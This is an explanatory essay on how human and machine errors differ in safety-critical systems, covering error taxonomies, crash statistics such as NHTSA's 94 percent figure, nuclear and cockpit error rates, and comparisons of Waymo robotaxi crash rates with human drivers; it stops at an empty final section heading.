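# How human errors and machine errors differ in safety-critical systems, and what that means for sharing control

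## What counts as a human error or a machine error

Cars, airliners, power stations and surgical robots are safety-critical systems, meaning that a failure in one can kill or injure people or badly damage its surroundings. People share control of them with automatic systems, and designers have argued since the 1950s about which jobs to give to each. The argument usually rests on the belief that people make many errors and machines few. Testing that belief takes care with words, because engineers and psychologists developed separate vocabularies for things going wrong.

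### Faults, errors and failures

Engineers' terms for error come from computing. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as an event in which a system's service departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's total state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the known or supposed cause of the error. A fault can lie dormant for years, and many errors never have an effect outside the system. The definition of failure also covers a system that meets a wrong specification, which matters for automation because a machine can do exactly what its designers specified and still cause a collision.

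*What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* (Mary Cummings, IEEE Spectrum, 2023) describes a March 2023 crash in which a Cruise robotaxi drove into the back of an articulated bus. Cruise blamed a software model that estimated where the bus ended from the dimensions of a normal bus and rejected laser-ranging data that had the correct position. The fault was the assumption about bus length, which was harmless with ordinary buses. The error was the wrong estimate of where this bus ended, and the failure was the collision.

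When a person drives the same car, errors can be sorted by what the driver intended, as the psychologist James Reason does in *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*. A driver who means to brake but presses the accelerator has made a slip, because the plan was right but the action went wrong. A driver who sees the bus slowing, checks a mirror and forgets about the bus has had a lapse, which is a failure of memory. A driver who wrongly decides there is room to pull in behind the bus has made a mistake, because the action went as intended but the plan was bad. Reason divides mistakes into misapplied rules, when the situation looked familiar, and failures of knowledge, when it was new and no rule fitted. HSE, the UK's workplace safety regulator, calls deliberate rule-breaking a violation and keeps it separate from error.

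The crash of Air France Flight 447 is harder to classify. The plane went down in the Atlantic in 2009 after ice in the pitot-static system, which measures airspeed, gave the pilots false readings. The ice was the fault and the false readings were the error. Cummings (2014), in *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?*, attributes the crash to pilot error and says the crew could not cope with the uncertainty because they lacked the right knowledge or expertise. In Reason's terms, that is a knowledge-based mistake. But an investigator could also trace the cause from the crew to the readings, then to the ice, and then to whoever chose the probes and wrote the training syllabus. Whether the accident is classified as human or mechanical depends on where the investigator stops.

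A workable convention is to name an error after whoever or whatever was acting when it occurred, and to trace the fault separately. The Cruise crash was then a machine error with a human fault behind it, and Flight 447 was a human error that followed an equipment fault. The size of the harm does not indicate the size of the error. Reason points out that switching on the kettle instead of the toaster is funny, while a similar action slip at Chernobyl was a necessary link in a catastrophe.

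Under traded control, a person and an automatic system take turns, as when a driver lets the car steer itself on the motorway and takes the wheel back at the exit. Under shared control, both act on the same task at once, as when a lane-keeping motor and the driver's hands turn one steering wheel. The landing of an Airbus A320 on the Hudson River in 2009 involved a good deal of shared control. The captain chose the river, while the flight computers, according to Cummings, trimmed the aircraft, computed the ideal glide speed and adjusted the pitch for landing, which pilots find difficult to hold by hand.

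### Fitts's list and its critics

The older way to divide work between people and machines was to list what each does better. In 1951, a US National Research Council committee preparing for a national air traffic control system compared the abilities of people and machines in a report edited by the psychologist Paul Fitts. Engineers later nicknamed the result MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at". Cummings gives a version with eight entries, paraphrased below.

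| Attribute | Machine | Person |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Fast | Slow by comparison |
| Power | Strong and steady | Weak by comparison |
| Consistency | Ideal for repetition | Unreliable; learns and tires |
| Information capacity | Many channels | Mostly one channel |
| Memory | Literal reproduction | Principles and strategies |
| Reasoning | Deductive and fast; poor at correcting errors | Inductive and slow; good at correcting errors |
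| Sensing | Good at measuring, poor at patterns | Wide range, with judgment |
| Perceiving | Copes badly with variation and noise | Copes better with variation; noise still interferes |

The rows on consistency and reasoning in Fitts's list contain most of the modern claim that people err often and recover well. Fitts and his co-authors were more careful than many who borrowed from them. They warned that nobody could foresee what machines might later do, and by 1962 Fitts thought he had fallen into a trap by trying to make a list. The entries do go out of date. In 2014 Cummings wrote that immature computer vision made it extremely difficult for a driverless car to interpret a traffic officer's gestures, and nine years later she was writing about hundreds of self-driving cars on the streets of San Francisco.

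The list's age is a smaller problem than what the list encourages engineers to assume, which is that they can give a human's task to a machine and everything else will stay the same. Critics call this the substitution myth, a label that *De-skilling, Cognitive Offloading, and Misplaced Responsibilities* (2025) extends to AI tools for designers. Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, argue that asking "who does what" cannot work as a method because the real effects of automation are qualitative, changing human practice and forcing people to adapt their skills and routines. For example, the list counts consistency as a machine strength, but Cummings describes driverless mining trucks that followed the same tracks so consistently that they wore ruts in the road. The ruts made the road difficult for vehicles with drivers, and engineers had to program some variation back in.

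Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, had already found the awkward part for operators. A designer who regards the operator as unreliable automates whatever can be automated and leaves the rest, so the operator inherits an arbitrary collection of tasks that the designer could not think how to automate. Those tend to be the hard ones, and automation has meanwhile taken away the easy work on which the operator kept in practice. (Long spells of monitoring do further damage.)

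Cummings keeps the list's basic premise and adds a variable, uncertainty. Well-rehearsed skills with clear feedback, such as holding an aircraft on heading and altitude, are the best candidates for automation, provided the sensors are reliable. Rule-following comes next, if the rules are well tested. She wants people and computers to work together when the situation is ambiguous. This is a better guide than the list alone because it bases the choice on the task and its conditions at the time, rather than on what machines are like in general.

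### What "94 percent" and "80 percent" measure

Advocates of automation often cite a statistic without examining the task. The most famous comes from the US road safety agency, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Between July 2005 and December 2007, its researchers investigated 5,470 crashes on the scene, a sample representing about 2.19 million crashes nationwide. They normally gave each crash one "critical reason". NHTSA's *Critical Reasons for Crashes Investigated in the National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation* (2018) attributes that reason to the driver in 94 percent of crashes, the vehicle in 2 percent and the environment in 2 percent, and lists it as unknown in the other 2 percent. Visual Expert cites a 1979 study led by Treat that put the contribution of driver error at 92.6 percent.

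NHTSA defines the critical reason as the immediate reason for the event that led to the first impact, often the last failure in a causal chain, and states that it is "not intended to be interpreted as the cause of the crash". Each crash is assigned only one critical reason. If a distracted driver on worn tyres crashes at a badly lit junction, the researcher records only one of those three factors as the critical reason. The survey's vehicle data were also limited, because researchers did not inspect vehicles in detail and relied mainly on what they could see from outside.

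The survey also uses the word "error" loosely. Of the crashes that the researchers assigned to drivers, 41 percent involved recognition errors such as inattention, 33 percent decision errors and 11 percent performance errors such as overcorrecting. The decision errors include illegal manoeuvres and driving too fast for conditions, some of which HSE would class as violations. Another 7 percent were "non-performance" errors, most commonly sleep, which hardly counts as an error on Reason's scheme because a sleeping driver intends nothing.

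The 94% figure spread anyway. Elan Head reported in The Air Current in early 2022 that NHTSA had itself used the figure to promote automated vehicles and had just removed it from its website, partly under pressure from Jennifer Homendy, chair of the National Transportation Safety Board. Critics in Streetsblog's *The 94% Error* (2020) made the more practical argument that blaming drivers for nearly everything keeps communities from adopting policies and road designs that would save lives.

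The share of accidents attributed to human error is a poor measure of how badly pilots perform, because it rises when machines fail less often. Wisk, an air-taxi developer backed by Boeing, gave as a reason to remove the pilot a Boeing finding that human error accounts for about 80 percent of airplane accidents today, whereas mechanical failure accounted for 80 percent in the earliest days of flight. An invented airline industry might have 100 accidents a year, 80 of them mechanical and 20 human. If better engines and airframes cut the mechanical accidents to 5, human error would account for 20 of the remaining 25, or 80 percent, even though the pilots performed exactly as before.

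A forecast also requires the fraction *p* of driver-assigned crashes that automation would avoid, and the number *n* of new crashes it would add for every 100 that happen today. The net saving per 100 crashes is then 94*p* − *n*. If *p* is 0.5 and *n* is 20, automation prevents a net 27 crashes in every 100. If *p* is 0.3 and *n* is 30, it adds about two. These values are made up, but the survey is consistent with both pairs because it contains no information about *p* or *n*.

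Part of *n* comes from the people who build the machine. Bainbridge noted in 1983 that designers' errors can be a major source of operating problems, and that people who had collected data on them were reluctant to publish because the figures were hard to interpret. Forty years later, Cummings made the same case about cars, arguing that human error has moved from the end of the causal chain to the beginning, into the code, where it is hidden and harder to mitigate. Besides the bus collision, she lists a Pony.ai car that hit a sign in October 2021, a TuSimple truck that hit a concrete barrier in April 2022, and a Cruise robotaxi that stopped halfway through a left turn in June 2022, in the path of an oncoming Prius. She blames faulty software for all of them. Four crashes can't establish a rate, but they do show that a vehicle without a driver can still crash because of human error.

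Crash surveys also leave out the harm that people prevented. Jon Holbrook, a cognitive scientist at NASA whose work Head describes, used data from observers on routine airline flights and found that pilots step in to manage an aircraft malfunction on 20 percent of normal flights. Extrapolating, he estimated more than 157,000 such interventions for every accident in which pilot error contributed to a destroyed aircraft or a death. Not all of these interventions prevented an accident, since many of the malfunctions would not have brought the aircraft down, and automation might have managed some of them alone. Still, the ratio shows how lopsided the record is, because investigators write up accidents at length and hardly anyone counts the successful interventions.

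### Kaliardos's objections, and a reply

In *Enough Fluff*, a conference paper from the US Federal Aviation Administration, Kaliardos (2022) combines these complaints to attack the "80 percent" argument directly. He calls it illogical to conclude that replacing people would largely eliminate their errors. Automation introduces its own errors and failures, which its advocates typically leave out. When tasks change hands, human errors shift, often to places where they have more serious consequences. People also contribute to safety by adapting during ordinary operation, which few researchers study. The label "error" depends on a definition, and a yes-or-no definition may not suit the analysis. In many accidents, the pilots were struggling to understand what was happening, for instance to diagnose a failed automatic system, and more sophisticated automation may make that harder.

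Kaliardos also doubts that anyone can say in general what machines can do. He thinks no theory predicts which functions will automate well, so designers should rely on demonstrations of a particular function in a particular environment. "Automated" is also not a property of a whole vehicle. He takes three driving functions (speed, steering and responding to objects), gives each a normal and a fallback mode, separates performing the function from checking conditions, and separates decisions from actions. This gives 24 combinations, without specifying which ones the person performs.

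These arguments refute the claim that automation will "eliminate" error. They do much less to weaken the more modest claim that automation can reduce harm, and Kaliardos offers no counts that would. A machine can introduce new errors and still do less harm than the person it replaced, if the old errors were frequent and the new ones are few or mild. Cummings, who is not enthusiastic about removing people, says that automation easily outperforms humans at many skill-based tasks. Autopilots hold an aircraft steady for far longer than a pilot can, aircraft have for years landed themselves more precisely and smoothly than people land them, and radar-equipped cars can brake much more effectively than a driver, who needs about half a second to respond. NHTSA's breakdown also supports the modest claim, because an automatic braking system does not become inattentive or fall asleep, whatever other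 faults it may have.

Some of the safety gain from automation may come from changes it requires in the surrounding system. Head gives the example of the January 2020 helicopter crash that killed Kobe Bryant and eight others, in which the pilot continued into cloud and became disoriented. An autonomous aircraft presumably would not become disoriented, and it also would not be allowed to stray into cloud. The procedures and infrastructure it would need for low-level flight would make piloted helicopters safer too. A before-and-after comparison could therefore attribute to the machine an improvement that came from the new airspace rules.

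The remaining dispute is about which errors disappear in each function, which new ones appear, and how much harm each kind does, all of which are matters of fact. The common claim is that people err more often but recover more easily, while machine errors are rarer, repeat themselves and are harder to undo. Testing this claim means comparing how often people and machines err in the same task, whether the same error recurs in the same situation, and how each returns to safety afterwards. It also means comparing what each can sense, what each can convey to others through movement and timing alone, and how long each is unavailable because of rest or repair. On any of these measures, a person may do better in one task and a machine in another, and traded or shared control must be designed around these differences.

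## How often people and machines err

An error rate is the number of errors divided by the number of chances to err. Much of the disagreement about people's and machines' error rates comes from how those chances are counted. Errors are hard to count too, because accident records include only the ones that ended badly. Airlines and nuclear engineers have tried to count the others.

### Errors in cockpits and control rooms

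In a Line Operations Safety Audit (LOSA), a trained observer sits in the spare cockpit seat on a scheduled flight and records the crew's errors. The airline promises not to discipline anyone for the recorded errors. The psychologist Robert Helmreich and his group at the University of Texas developed the method with airlines in the 1990s. His paper *On Error Management* (2000) reports that crews made an average of two errors a flight. About 85 percent of the errors had no consequence, meaning that they neither led to another error nor left the aircraft somewhere it should not have been, such as too high on the approach. The other 15 percent amount to roughly one consequential error every three flights.

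The average depends on what the observer counts as an error. More than half of the errors on Helmreich's list were deliberate departures from procedure, such as running a checklist from memory, which HSE would class as violations. Only 2 percent of these had consequences. Errors that came from a lack of skill or knowledge made up 6 percent of the total, and 69 percent of them had consequences. Without the violations, the average falls to about 0.9 errors a flight. Even that may be an undercount, since observers cannot see bad decisions that pilots keep to themselves.

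Nuclear engineers need a probability for each human action, because the risk analysis of a plant combines the chance that a pump fails with the chance that an operator forgets to start the spare one. Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann's 1983 handbook for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission gives such probabilities and a method for using them, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP). The analyst splits a task into steps, such as reading a gauge or closing a valve, and looks up a basic error probability for each. The analyst then adjusts these probabilities for stress and experience and combines the steps in a branching diagram of what could go right or wrong.

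The handbook's error probabilities vary widely with conditions. An operator who ticks off the items on a written list of up to ten has about a 0.001 chance of skipping any given item. On a longer list, the chance is 0.003. It rises to 0.05 if the operator has a written procedure but does not use it, and to 0.25 for a skilled operator who has to make decisions under extreme stress. Small probabilities also add up over a long task. If each of thirty steps has an independent 0.003 chance of being skipped, the chance of skipping at least one is 1 − 0.997³⁰, or about 9 percent.

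Swain and Guttmann had few error records from nuclear plants, so they drew on simulators, laboratory work and other industries, and filled the gaps with their own judgment. They gave their results wide margins, typically a factor of three in each direction for the simplest steps, so an estimate of 0.001 means something between 0.0003 and 0.003. The THERP figures are informed estimates of what operators would do, unlike the LOSA figures, which are counts of what crews did. In both, the error rate for most routine work is somewhere between one action in a thousand and one in ten.

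### Dividing deaths by decisions

Estimating error rates from deaths gives a very different impression. *Humans are very reliable agents* (Vance, 2022) assumes roughly one US traffic death per 100 million miles and 100 driver decisions per mile, which gives one fatal decision in 10 billion. (The percentage Vance gives for this has one nine too many.) The death rate is about right, since *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts it between 1.1 and 1.4 per 100 million miles since 2014. The 100 decisions per mile is a guess, and Vance calls the numbers rough.

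Lala (2021), in *Autonomous Vehicles*, did a similar calculation to estimate how often a driverless car's perception system could mistake a person for a plastic bag and still be no more dangerous than a human driver. He divided deaths per hour of driving by the number of safety-critical decisions per hour, assuming more decisions in difficult conditions.

| Calculation | Harm | Assumed chances to err | Harm per chance |
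|---|---|---|---|
| Vance, driving | 1 death per 100 million miles | 100 a mile | 1 in 10 billion |
| Vance, airline flying | A handful of fatal crashes in 40 million flights | 100 a flight | About 1 in 1 billion |
| Lala, motorway in daylight | 5.5 deaths per 10 million hours | 10 an hour | 5.5 in 100 million |
| Lala, city traffic, night or bad weather | 5.5 deaths per 10 million hours | 100 an hour | 5.5 in 1 billion |

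Lala's estimates of fatal errors per driving decision are 55 to 550 times as high as Vance's, almost entirely because Lala assumes fewer decisions an hour. Vance's 100 decisions a mile comes to 4,000 an hour at 40 miles an hour, which is 40 to 400 times Lala's figure. Their death rates are close, at 4 per 10 million hours for Vance at that speed and 5.5 for Lala. Lala thinks critical decisions come every few seconds in really demanding driving. One every three seconds would be 1,200 an hour, which would lower his estimate to about one in 2 billion. His calculation also treats every death as a failure of perception. If perception caused only some of them, the standard for the machine would be stricter still.

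Readers of Vance's essay questioned its assumptions. One objected that drivers do not make 100 life-or-death decisions a mile, and that the next decision can correct most wrong ones. Another gave some of the credit to the engineers who design roads and cars so that small errors do not kill. A third thought deaths were the wrong measure, since people probably have many more near-misses than a machine and fewer spectacular crashes. A further objection was that the tasks are a selected sample, because a task people could not do reliably would not exist or would be less demanding. Vance's figures for guns also leave out suicides and murders, which Vance defended by saying that deliberate harm is a different problem from error.

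The most important question in comparing people with robotaxis is whether to count drunk and distracted drivers. One commenter pointed out that the human death rate includes them, and that a rested, attentive driver does much better. Another replied that if robots replace all drivers, the right comparison is the average that includes drunk drivers. If they replace taxi drivers first, the right comparison is the average taxi driver, who is probably sober.

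Most of these objections come down to a missing term. The chance that a decision kills someone is the chance that the decision is wrong multiplied by the chance that a wrong decision kills:

P(death per decision) = P(error per decision) × P(death given error)

If drivers got one decision in a thousand wrong, which is THERP's figure for a careful person with a checklist, Vance's result would mean that one driving error in 10 million is fatal. The ratio is similar for airline flying, where the errors were observed rather than assumed. Two errors a flight over 40 million flights a year is 80 million errors, and if a "handful" of fatal crashes means four, there is one for every 20 million errors. So Vance's number depends at least as much on how well roads, cars and other people keep errors from becoming fatal as it does on drivers, and it doesn't show that people seldom err.

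The same gap undermines comparisons between Vance's number and the accuracy of a machine-learning model. Vance compared human drivers with text-generation models that were 99.997 percent reliable and found people ahead by about five orders of magnitude. Lala noted that a false-negative rate of 0.01 to 0.1 percent counts as excellent for most machine-learning algorithms, but is thousands of times too high for his standard. But one misclassified image need not cause a death, because a car classifies the same pedestrian repeatedly, usually with several kinds of sensor, and can slow down when the result is uncertain. The safety of the whole car therefore has to be measured on the road.

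### California's test cars, 2014 to 2016

In *Hands Off the Wheel in Autonomous Vehicles?*, Banerjee, Jha and colleagues (2018) concluded from early road data that self-driving cars were, mile for mile, 15 to 4,000 times as likely as human drivers to have an accident. The data came from reports that manufacturers had to file with California's Department of Motor Vehicles about cars under test with a human driver ready to take over. Over 26 months, 144 cars from 12 manufacturers drove 1,116,605 miles in autonomous mode and had 42 accidents and 5,328 disengagements, in which control passed from the software to the human driver. The researchers traced 64 percent of the disengagements to the machine-learning system.

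That range is so wide because the manufacturers had little in common, and a combined average would describe none of them. Waymo, then Google's project, drove about 95 percent of the miles and had a disengagement roughly every 2,300 miles. Mercedes-Benz had one roughly every 1.8 miles. GM's Cruise reported 14 accidents in about 10,000 miles. Banerjee and colleagues also calculated reliability per mission, by which the cars were 4.22 times worse than airplanes and 2.5 times better than surgical robots.

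Disengagements are a poor count of machine errors. Some happened because the software froze or failed to see the vehicle ahead, but others happened because a cautious test driver felt uneasy and took the wheel. A company with nervous drivers would report more of them with identical software. The accident count is more complete than the one for human drivers, because California required a report for property damage of any amount, while people leave many small crashes unreported. In both accidents described in detail, another driver hit the test car from behind and was legally to blame, but Banerjee and colleagues thought that the test cars' hesitant behaviour was partly responsible. The study's 42 accidents and thousands of takeovers are good evidence that prototypes in 2016 needed constant supervision, however errors are defined, but they are close to useless for estimating how many times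 more often machines err than people.

### Robotaxis on city streets

Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report crashes that happen with automated driving engaged, but trends in these reports are easy to misread. The Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) counted 69 Waymo crashes in Los Angeles County in 2024 and 219 in 2025. The growth of the fleet explains that increase. The article also reported that Waymo's crashes per million miles had fallen from about 57 in 2023 to fewer than six in 2026. Better driving is probably only part of the reason, because in June 2025 NHTSA raised the amount of damage that triggers a report, and many scrapes dropped out of the files.

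The most careful independent comparison comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compares about 50 million miles that Waymo's cars drove without a human driver between 2021 and 2024 with about 222 billion miles that people drove in the same urban areas. It excludes motorways, where Waymo's driverless cars did not then operate. To make the crashes comparable, the researchers read the description of every incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for only 22 percent of the incidents across all companies.

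The result depends heavily on this filter. The files held 372 incidents with driverless Waymo cars on public roads, or about 7.4 per million miles, nearly twice the human rate of 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles. The filter left 64 incidents, or 1.28 per million miles, which is about a third of the human rate. To close that gap, the researchers would have had to dismiss about 140 reportable crashes by mistake. They checked their decisions against signs of police involvement in the files, which appeared in 16 percent of the incidents they had judged too minor to report. If the share were the same for Waymo and all such incidents were counted, its rate would be about 2.3 per million miles, still more than 40 percent below the human rate. So the exact ratio depends on judgment, but Waymo's crash rate is probably lower than the human rate.

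Waymo publishes its own comparison with human drivers, which by June 2026 covered 271.3 million driverless miles in five metropolitan areas. The comparison focuses on crashes that cause injuries or set off airbags, which are harder to overlook. Waymo also raises the human injury rate to allow for the 32 percent of injury crashes that people do not report, and weights the human figures towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most.

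| Comparison | Outcome | Driverless, per million miles | People, per million miles | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teoh and colleagues, 50 million miles | Police-reportable crash | 1.28 | 4.06 | 0.32 (95% interval 0.25–0.40) |
| Teoh and colleagues, 50 million miles | Injury crash | 0.28 | 1.49 | 0.19 (0.11–0.32) |
| Waymo, 271.3 million miles | Injury crash | 0.67 | 3.77 | 0.18 |
| Waymo, 271.3 million miles | Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 0.18 |
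| Waymo, 271.3 million miles | Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.05 |

The two studies' injury rates for Waymo differ by more than a factor of two, as do their rates for human drivers, because Waymo counts milder injuries and adjusts for underreporting. The ratios between the Waymo and human rates are still nearly identical, which is reassuring because Teoh and colleagues do not work for Waymo and used a different method. The ratio for serious injuries rests on only about three crashes, compared with about 58 that Waymo expected from human drivers. With so few crashes, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 85 to 99 percent.

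All these rates count vehicles in crashes, but people often mistakenly compare them with rates that count crashes. In 2022, the US had 5.9 million police-reported crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A robotaxi fleet that crashed exactly as often as human drivers would look about 75 percent worse if its crashed-vehicle rate were compared with the national crash rate.

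*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a comparison by Waymo and the reinsurance company Swiss Re that used insurance claims, which do not depend on police reports. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars had 88 percent fewer property-damage claims and 92 percent fewer injury claims than human drivers. Compared with people driving the newest cars, which have modern driver-assistance features, the reductions were 86 and 90 percent, so newer cars explain little of the difference.

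None of these ratios measures error directly, because a car can crash without erring, as when a truck hits it while it is stopped at a red light. Teoh and colleagues judged that the Waymo was, or may have been, the main contributor in 10 of the 64 crashes, or one per 5 million miles. But they relied on descriptions written by the operators, who have a reason to describe their cars favorably. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found how strong this effect can be when he used a language model to read similar descriptions from all the companies. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the driverless or supervised car was the striking vehicle, but the model identified it as such from the text in only seven.

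Rear-end collisions allow a cleaner comparison because the following driver has usually made the error, and the points of contact show which vehicle was following. In two-vehicle crashes, human drivers ran into the back of another vehicle 0.43 times per million miles and Waymo's cars 0.04 times, a ratio of 0.09 with an interval from 0.02 to 0.37. Other drivers ran into the back of Waymo's cars at 0.60 times the human rate, with an interval from 0.35 to 1.03, which just includes no difference. Jang reached a similar result without mileage data. He divided the number of times vehicles struck another from behind by the number of times they were struck from behind, using the second number as a measure of how much they were on the road. This ratio is 1 for human drivers. It was 0.121 for driverless cars, and 0.143 without Waymo, with an interval from zero to 0.45. Abrupt braking could lower the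 ratio for driverless cars by causing others to hit them more often, but Jang saw no sign of it in how the cars were moving at impact.

The advantage varies by type of crash. Teoh and colleagues found 85 percent fewer single-vehicle crashes. In Waymo's larger data, injury crashes between vehicles at intersections were down 96 percent, while injuries in rear-end collisions were down only 48 percent, which makes sense if most of those collisions now result from other people's errors. Teoh and colleagues had only three crashes with cyclists, too few to tell whether Waymo was much better or much worse than people (ratio 1.19, interval 0.38 to 3.69). With five times the miles, Waymo reports 86 percent fewer injury crashes with cyclists.

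There are reasons to discount these ratios somewhat. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the reportable crashes had nobody inside, so there were fewer people to hurt. Jang estimates that empty cars account for about 42 percent of the apparent difference between driverless and human crashes in how often someone is injured. Empty cars do prevent injuries, but not by driving better, and they add traffic. The roads differed too: 48 percent of Waymo's crashes happened where the speed limit was 25 miles an hour or less, compared with 8 percent of the human crashes, although the limit was missing for about a quarter of the human ones. Correcting for this would require miles driven by speed limit, which nobody publishes. Waymo's figures for human drivers also do not separate night from day.

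The human crash rate includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, which is appropriate for judging whether a city has fewer crashes with robotaxis. A comparison with sober professional drivers would favor robotaxis less, by an unknown amount. Waymo says that no public data exist on crashes per mile among taxi and ride-hailing drivers, so the commenter's question about the average taxi driver can't be answered yet.

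### How many miles a death rate needs

Fatal crashes are so rare that we can learn almost nothing about them from 50 million miles of driving. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes involving a driverless Waymo over that distance. Among human drivers, they found 4,895 vehicles in fatal crashes, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, Waymo's fleet would have had about 1.1 vehicles in fatal crashes, with about a one-in-three chance of having none.

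If fatal crashes occur at random at a rate *r* per mile, the chance of seeing none in *n* miles is e^(−*rn*). To be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below *r*, an operator needs this chance to be below 0.05, so *n* must be at least 3/*r*. For a rate of 2.2 per 100 million miles, that is about 136 million miles without a fatal crash. Waymo has driven twice that distance, but the Los Angeles Times lists three deadly collisions involving its cars: a pile-up in San Francisco that included an empty Waymo, a crash in Arizona in which a motorcyclist hit a Waymo, and a collision in Dallas in August 2026 that killed a pedestrian. The Waymo did not appear to be at fault in any of them, but they should be included in the comparison because the human figures count vehicles regardless of fault.

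Two of the three happened before the end of June 2026, within Waymo's 271.3 million miles. Human drivers would have had about six in that distance. If there were no others, the difference is encouraging, but a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have two or fewer about 6 percent of the time. The estimate is crude, since the human rate comes from earlier years and a slightly different set of cities. Still, it fits the French technology site Clubic's report, in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*, that Waymo does not yet have enough miles to give a separate figure for fatal crashes.

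A large reduction in fatal crashes can be detected fairly soon, but a modest one will take a very long time to detect. Distinguishing a fleet that is 20 percent safer than human drivers from one that is no safer would take roughly 3.5 billion miles, the distance over which human drivers would have about 77 fatal crashes. Waymo added about 50 million miles in the spring of 2026, and at that pace it would reach the total in about 17 years. By then its software will have changed many times, so the early miles will no longer reflect the cars in use. For now, most of the argument therefore rests on injuries and airbag deployments. It is reasonable to expect deaths to fall when serious injuries fall by 95 percent, but this assumes that the rare fatal crashes resemble the more common ones that cause injuries. That assumption might not hold for a machine, which could avoid nearly all ordinary collisions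 yet fail badly in some situation that a person would find easy.

A crash rate from one kind of road is also poor evidence of the rate on another. Waymo's published comparison covers only surface streets in cities with little snow. In November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after a string of incidents, and the company suspended freeway service everywhere, as CBS News reported in *Miami police cruiser and Waymo collide, sending 1 to the hospital*. Most other companies do not publish their mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates. William Riggs, who studies driverless cars at the University of San Francisco, told the Los Angeles Times that the best systems crash less often than people, but that he could not say the same of the industry as a whole.

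### Where people do err more often

On mapped city streets in mild weather, people err more often than at least one machine driver, Waymo's. Average drivers have about three times as many reportable crashes per mile as Waymo's cars, about five times as many injury crashes, and roughly eleven times as many collisions in which they hit the car in front. Adjusting for Waymo's empty cars and slow roads would shrink the injury gap, but neither adjustment seems likely to close the gap in rear-end collisions. People did not err more often than the Californian prototypes of ten years earlier, so the pattern does not hold for machines in general. Whether people err more often than machines also remains unproven for fatal crashes, freeways and most other companies' cars.

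Evidence from cockpits and control rooms supports only a weaker version of the claim. People there make about two errors a flight, or one in every few hundred steps, and a computer running the same checklist will not skip a line because it is tired. But these rates come from jobs in which the machine already does the steady work and the crew is left with Bainbridge's leftover tasks. Nobody has given a machine the crew's whole job, including malfunctions and diversions, and found that it made two errors a flight or fewer, so there is no well-established machine error rate to compare with the human one for that work.

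## Why human errors come and go and machine errors repeat

A person and a machine with the same error rate can need very different safeguards. A driver who forgets to check a mirror will probably remember at the next junction, but a car whose software misjudges a certain kind of trailer will misjudge it again tomorrow, and so will every other car running that software. The difference comes from how long the cause of the error lasts and how many drivers or cars share it.

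### How long a fault lasts

Engineers sort physical faults by duration. A permanent fault, such as a cracked circuit board, stays until someone repairs it. A transient fault comes from outside the system and is gone in a moment, usually without damage. The standard example is a bit flip, in which a particle of cosmic radiation changes a 0 to a 1 in a computer's memory. An intermittent fault comes from inside the system and appears and disappears, like a loose connector that loses contact on rough roads. A technician who sees one odd reading can't tell whether the fault is transient or intermittent. Rerunning the calculation is enough to deal with a bit flip, but the loose connector will keep causing trouble until a mechanic finds it.

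A permanent fault can also cause errors that come and go. A wrong line of code is always there, but it causes no error until the program runs it with inputs that expose it. If that takes an unusual combination of timing and surroundings, the error might appear once a month, and testers may never reproduce it. Engineers call such faults elusive, and the errors they cause are hard to distinguish from random ones.

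Safety standards also distinguish random hardware failures from systematic failures. Nobody can predict when a particular resistor will burn out, but an engineer with records of 100,000 resistors can estimate how many will burn out in a year. A systematic failure results from a flaw in the specification, design or code, so it happens whenever the right conditions arise, and replacing the part with an identical one doesn't prevent it. Code doesn't wear out, so all failures caused by the code itself are systematic. The probability of a software failure is therefore the probability that the conditions that trigger it will arise.

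Self-driving cars can also fail when nothing is broken. Fu, Seemann and colleagues (2024), in *Characterization and Mitigation of Insufficiencies in Automated Driving Systems*, describe a car that is turning right while a pedestrian walks towards the road. The cameras detect and track the pedestrian correctly, but the software fails to predict that the pedestrian will cross, and the driver has to take over. The car industry calls this a functional insufficiency and covers it in ISO 21448, while ISO 26262 covers faults. Fu and colleagues classified more than 2,500 disengagements that companies reported to California for 2021, and found that insufficiencies caused roughly five times as many as faults did, though the companies' descriptions were often vague. Like a bug, an insufficiency is present in every car with the same software, but it is harder to catch because a monitor that looks for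 broken parts finds none.

### Why a lapse passes

The cause of a human slip or lapse is usually a temporary state of one person, such as tiredness or an interruption. A ringing phone distracts a driver only until it stops, and it doesn't distract the driver in the next lane. Human errors are not fully independent, though. A tired driver stays tired for hours, so errors bunch together, and people have long organised work around that. Casinos, for example, rotate their dealers because dealers make mistakes after too long at one task (Schneier and Sanders, 2025, *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*).

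School buses in Austin, Texas, carry cameras that film vehicles passing while the bus is stopped with its red lights on, and the school district's police mail a citation to the vehicle's registered owner. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* quotes an assistant chief who said that the police had issued more than 7,000 violations, and that about 98 percent of people who received one in the first semester did not receive a second. Waymo had received 24 violations.

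The comparison is less fair than it sounds because Waymo is one registered owner with many cars on the road all day. It would collect a second citation sooner than a commuter would, even if its cars drove exactly as commuters do. Human drivers also have a fine to remind them, and some passed the bus on purpose, which is a violation rather than a lapse. The 98 percent figure shows that most people who pass a stopped bus once don't make a habit of it, but it isn't enough to determine how much more persistent Waymo's errors were, because nobody counted how many stopped buses each driver or car met.

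### The arithmetic of repetition

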